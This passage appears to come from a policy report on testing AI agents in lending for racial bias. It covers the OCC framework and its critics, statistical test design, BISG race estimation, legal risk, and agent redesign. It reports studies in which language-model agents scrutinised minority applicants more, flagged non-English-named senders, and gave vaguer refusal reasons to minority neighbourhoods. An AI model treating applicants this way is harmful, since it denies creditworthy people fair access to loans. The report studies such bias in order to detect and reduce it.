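Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticized the framework in a November 23 news release, *OCC's New AI Framework for Banks Leaves Borrowers Behind* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the main points of an accompanying fact sheet. The group says the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, adds that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also says it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

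The OCC can fairly reply to the first point by citing the framework, which says AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, so a lender must still give specific reasons for a refusal. The framework also acknowledges that complex and opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. The OCC could also say that a document for examiners, which creates no requirements, is the wrong place for new fair lending rules. But examiners still have no particular test to run, such as comparing an agent's errors across groups.

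The complaint about boards is overstated. Under the framework's governance component, the board and senior management may identify accountable executives, assign responsibilities and receive information about important uses of AI. But Basil is right that "may" is a weak word for a duty that supervisors normally treat as basic.

His last criticism also has some merit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to set a separate AI risk appetite (a limit on how much of that risk they will accept). Yet according to Morrison Foerster's summary, under the same governance component, the board may set one. The two statements are compatible, because the limit is optional, but an examiner might still wonder whether to ask for it.

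Better Markets wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision they make with AI, and wants independent audits of lending models. Audits would do more to catch upstream errors, because an honest explanation can still rest on an income figure the agent got wrong. An auditor could find the mistake by comparing the agent's figures with the original documents, provided the audit covered the agent as well as the scoring model.

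### Requirements from the companies that buy mortgages

The OCC's framework covers national banks, but nonbank companies such as Rocket make more than half of American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy a large share of these companies' loans and can impose requirements on them as a condition of purchase.

Like Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac requires lenders to have AI policies. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac has required these policies to cover how lenders identify, measure and manage the risks of the AI and machine learning they use on its loans. Neither company exempts a tool because a person makes the final decision, so a mortgage lender cannot leave its document reader out of its AI policy just because the reader never approves anyone. These requirements are contract terms, and a lender that ignores them could lose its ability to sell loans, whereas a bank can depart from SR 26-2 without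 being criticized for it.

But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have more reason to worry about an agent overstating a borrower's income than understating it. An overstatement may leave them with a loan the borrower cannot repay, while an understatement that leads the lender to refuse the loan loses them only a little business. Their automated underwriting systems do process some applications that lenders later refuse, but those systems use whatever income the lender entered.

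## The case that the limit works only with testing and redesign

Regulators have not told lenders how to find out whose incomes an agent gets wrong. People who take an intermediate view of the upstream limit think its value depends on this kind of measurement. They accept that keeping agents away from the decision prevents some harm, since reviewers catch some mistakes. But a lender can't know how much bias gets past its reviewers without measuring it, and if the amount is large, the lender has to change the agent or the workflow.

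Agarwal and colleagues come close to this position. No person reviewed the decisions in their mortgage audit, so they do not know whether a reviewer would have caught the disparities, missed them or made them worse. They want lenders and regulators to have tests for language models' decisions and reasons before anyone uses the models in high-stakes finance. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to examine every step of an agent system, because it can scrutinize some applicants more than others even when outcomes are equal. The Massachusetts attorney general similarly faulted Earnest for not testing its underwriting model.

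Testing is already routine at large lenders. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance with it. But lenders usually rate a model's risk before testing it, and one vendor explained that "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk." Underwriting and pricing models get the full analysis, but an agent that only prepares files could easily get a much lighter one, even at a lender with a good testing programme.

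### A test for each task

To test extraction, the lender checks a sample of the agent's figures against the documents. It should count missing income separately from misspelled employer names, and note whether each error makes the applicant look richer or poorer. The lender can compare errors by type of income without knowing anyone's race.

For summaries, the lender makes counterfactual pairs from real files and asks a reader to decide on each masked summary. Suppose that in a test of 343 pairs, the reader approves only the Brendan Walsh version in 27 and only the Darnell Washington version in 10. McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues used, uses only the 37 pairs where the decisions differed. If changes were equally likely in both directions, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

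For triage, the lender records each file's route, the number of document requests, the waiting time and whether the applicant withdrew. The average wait for completed applications is misleading because it leaves out, for example, an applicant who gave up after six weeks. A better measure is the share of all applicants in each group who received a decision within, say, ten days.

A simulation by Zhao and colleagues suggests why document requests and other checks should be counted separately from approvals. They put 24,000 invented credit applications through committees of agents based on GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Whether majority or minority applicants were approved more often depended on the model and type of loan. But in all four setups, agents requested investigations of minority applicants more often, by 0.01 to 3.18 percentage points. Applicants who had lost income through a layoff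 had approval rates 0.6 to 7.9 points lower, and agents requested investigations of them 0.2 to 14.3 points more often. These are raw differences, and the smallest could easily be due to chance.

A lender could also test data extraction and ranking together. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a method for testing hiring software in which language model agents write matching applications, a model turns them into structured fields, and the software ranks the results. Adapted to lending, this method could reveal when a misread income moves a file down the queue.

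### How many applications a test needs

A small test will often miss a real difference, and the lender may mistake the result for proof of fairness. Statisticians commonly aim for 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of a given size four times out of five. They combine this with 5% significance, which means raising a false alarm one time in twenty when no difference exists. If two groups have rates *p* and *q*, the number of applications needed from each is roughly:

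applications per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

For fast-track rates of 80% and 75%, this gives 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,091. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula.

| What the lender compares | Difference to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Files with missing income | 2% and 6% | 376 per group |
| Decisions on paired summaries | 8% change one way, 3% the other | 343 pairs |
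| Files sent to the fast track | 80% and 75% | 1,094 per group |
| Withdrawals | 10% and 13% | 1,774 per group |
| Final approvals | 70% and 67.5% | 5,395 per group |

The paired test and the fast-track test are both meant to detect a net difference of 5 points, but the paired test needs a much smaller sample because both versions in a pair describe the same finances. A lender can also make pairs from any applicant's file. The fast-track test needs real applicants from each group, so a bank with 200 Black applicants a year would need more than five years to complete it. A vendor that serves many small banks could pool their results.

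The last row shows the approval gap from the earlier triage example. Detecting the 10-point difference in routing that caused this gap would take 294 applications per group, about an eighteenth as many as detecting the gap itself.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 15 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%. Agarwal and colleagues made 15 comparisons for each model and instruction, and used a standard correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the differences they reported.

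### Comparing the process with and without the agent

To measure how much of the bias reaches the applicant, a lender can randomly assign applications to be prepared by the agent or by staff, have the same underwriters decide on all of them, and compare the gap in decisions between groups under each method. Testing each task separately does not measure this.

Testing has to count everyone who applied. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of about 80,000 loans from an American fintech, covers only loan pricing. It notes that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random and offer fair terms to the rest, which an audit of pricing would not detect. Such an audit would also miss applicants who withdraw because an agent keeps asking for documents.

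This experiment needs a large sample because the lender is comparing the approval gap between groups under one method with the gap under the other. If approval rates are around 70%, detecting a 2.5-point change in the gap takes about 10,700 applications from each group under each method, or nearly 43,000 in total.

A less demanding option is the blind comparison suggested earlier, in which the agent and staff both prepare every file and a different underwriter decides on each version. Suppose the agent's version changes 5% of group B's decisions from approval to refusal and 2.5% from refusal to approval, while for group A it changes 2.5% in each direction. Detecting this difference between the groups would take about 1,560 applications per group. The real number would be higher, because underwriters sometimes disagree about identical files. The comparison also cannot measure withdrawals,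 since each applicant goes through only one process.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Since American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, most estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Black and colleagues note that lenders can still collect race from borrowers for testing but rarely do, partly because regulators have accepted the estimates. Small-business lenders should eventually have better data. A federal rule on reporting loans to women-owned and minority-owned firms takes full effect on January 1, 2028, according to PRIA's *New Rules Ban Lenders from Discouraging Credit Apps by Bias*, although KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) says regulators have narrowed its scope.

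Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

chance of a race, given surname and area = (share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race's population who live in the area) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. Her neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a ratio of 4 to 1, so the estimated chance that she is Black is 80%. For the same applicant in a neighbourhood where the numbers were reversed, the estimate would be 20%.

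The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, but Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname often live near one another. The method also relies on the census, which often undercounts minority groups and leaves many of their less common names out of its surname files, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

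BISG's errors in estimating race can be large. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared BISG's estimates with the race that Paycheck Protection Program borrowers had reported. For Black borrowers, BISG made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications, partly because Black and White Americans share many surnames. The researchers also judged the race of applicants on Lendio from LinkedIn photographs, a method that matched borrowers' own answers much better. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points by this measure but 1.3 points by BISG.

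A simple example shows how wrong labels can hide a gap. Suppose an agent sends 80% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants to the fast track. Among the applicants BISG labels Black, 60% really are, and among those it labels White, 5% are actually Black. The fast-track rates for the two labelled groups would be 74% and 79.5%, so the 10-point gap would look like 5.5 points. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of people labelled Black who are Black − share of people labelled White who are Black)

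To detect the smaller gap, the lender would need about 925 applications per group instead of 294. But the formula assumes that mislabelled applicants fare the same as others of their race, which is often untrue. Using voter records and car insurance premiums from North Carolina, Xin and colleagues found that labelling errors varied with a neighbourhood's wealth and racial makeup. An estimated gap can therefore be too large as well as too small. A bigger sample would not fix this, because the two usual ways of turning BISG estimates into a gap do not generally converge on the true figure as the data grow (*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, 2025).

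*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction. Its main assumption is that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race with the same recorded characteristics in the same area. Language model agents may violate this assumption by reacting to surnames. The models that Toles and colleagues tested, for instance, singled out transfers from senders with non-English names.

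Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem because the lender chooses the names. Comparing extraction errors by type of income also avoids it. A lender could start with these tests and use BISG estimates as a rough check on real outcomes.

### Models that change and corrections that may be unlawful

A good result can go out of date when the vendor updates its model or the lender edits an instruction. The lender can keep a fixed set of documents and pairs and rerun it after every change. Staff copy the correct figures by hand only once, so repeating the extraction test takes little work. A lender that reran one test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm a bad result on fresh files before replacing the agent.

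A lender's response to a real disparity can create legal risk. Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied fear that using race at any point in building a model would be disparate treatment. Some withhold both race data and fairness test results from the people who build their models. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they may run it, so that they cannot use it to work out applicants' race.

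Federal officials have encouraged this caution. The FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against disparate impact claims, and that racial balancing is itself discrimination. It cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the Constitution bars the government from coercing employers into policies motivated by race. It also lists BISG among "dodgy statistical methodologies".

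The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) replies that disparate impact law is entirely different from affirmative action. In its view, the law encourages developers to test their systems and adjust the design to identify qualified people accurately.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court case that the FTC relies on, offers some support for each side. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black ones, and the Court ruled against the city. But the majority added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender takes less legal risk when it chooses between two versions of an agent before using either than when it moves particular applicants to the fast track because of their race.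 Teaching an agent to look for applicants' second jobs is even less risky, because it helps everyone who has one.

Testing also creates evidence that someone could use against the lender. ECOA partly addresses this by letting lenders keep the results of some voluntary tests confidential if they correct the problems they find. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, so it excludes analyses of existing loan files but probably includes tests that use counterfactual pairs. The CFPB's 2026 rule amended the privilege without removing it, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*.

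### Changing the agent or the workflow

The best evidence that redesign can work comes from simulated hiring. Zhao and colleagues first measured where agents treated matching candidates differently, then tested three sets of instructions using a combined score for unequal treatment, where lower is better. A general reminder to avoid bias raised the score from 8.6 to 10.1. Similar prompts often failed in lending too. The score was nearly unchanged, at 8.8, when agents used a structured ledger to list direct evidence, missing evidence and proxies separately.

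To address the specific problems they had found, the researchers told agents, for example, not to treat missing information as suspicious and to request investigations by the same standard for everyone. These instructions cut the score by 72%, to 2.4. The share of candidates hired fell by less than two percentage points, so the agents had not simply become more lenient. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same two occupations they had used to diagnose the problems, and did not test them in their credit simulation.

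**Fixed templates** have weaker support. The ledger, the closest thing to a template in this research, more than halved unequal suspicion but roughly tripled the differences in outcomes. A credit memo template limited to facts, however, would leave out the kind of evaluative sentence that Nghiem and colleagues found unstable. It could also require a field for other income or for the applicant's explanation of a missed payment. Whether this would narrow gaps in lending decisions remains untested.

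Quotations linked to source documents let software check that the quoted words appear in the file. This should help catch invented or misread facts, but not omissions. There is no direct evidence that linked quotations reduce differences between groups.

**Removing proxies** helps in some cases. The tests of loan decisions suggest that a lender should at least withhold a neighbourhood's racial makeup, which an agent does not need. But other information can still produce a gap. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied scoring models using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A simple model that excluded sensitive characteristics still had an impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group. In the hiring simulation, proxies such as the university a candidate attended were the hardest problem to fix.

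Randomly routing a sample of files is more useful for measuring the slow track's effect than for removing bias. Detecting a fall in the approval rate from 75% to 65% would take about 330 files on each track. A lender should limit the sample to files that can safely wait, because some applicants would face an avoidable delay.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders that find a disparity in a scoring model often look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. One engineer called this "an old school method" and said it no longer works. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best.

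Lenders differ widely in how much model performance they will give up to reduce a disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several thresholds in use, including a loss of one or two percentage points, a loss within the model's margin of error, and any result better than an earlier version of the lender's system. Some lenders accept no loss. One vendor complained that modellers who tolerate a decline of several percent before they retrain an ageing model will not accept the same decline to reduce a disparity.

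Good evidence from scoring models shows that redesign can reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. Alcarva raised the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 by giving some past applications more weight in training. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. American lenders may hesitate to copy this method because it uses group membership during training. They also usually cannot retrain a vendor's language model.

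For an agent, the alternatives are different models, instructions, templates and routing rules. The audit by Agarwal and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and instructions, which amounts to a small search of this kind. A lender that looked only at denial rates would choose Mistral with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, which had the smallest gap. But without that instruction, Mistral had also given applicants from minority neighbourhoods more and vaguer reasons for refusal. The lender therefore has to compare document requests and stated reasons as well as outcomes. It should also retest the chosen combination on new files, because the best result among many will be partly due to chance.

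A lender that finds a better agent does not have to use it. Executives at the lenders covered by the interviews could reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. One lawyer said that without that risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Most interviewees worried more about examiners than about private lawsuits, and they spoke before federal agencies abandoned disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) argues that much of the risk has moved to the states, which gives multistate lenders a reason to keep testing.
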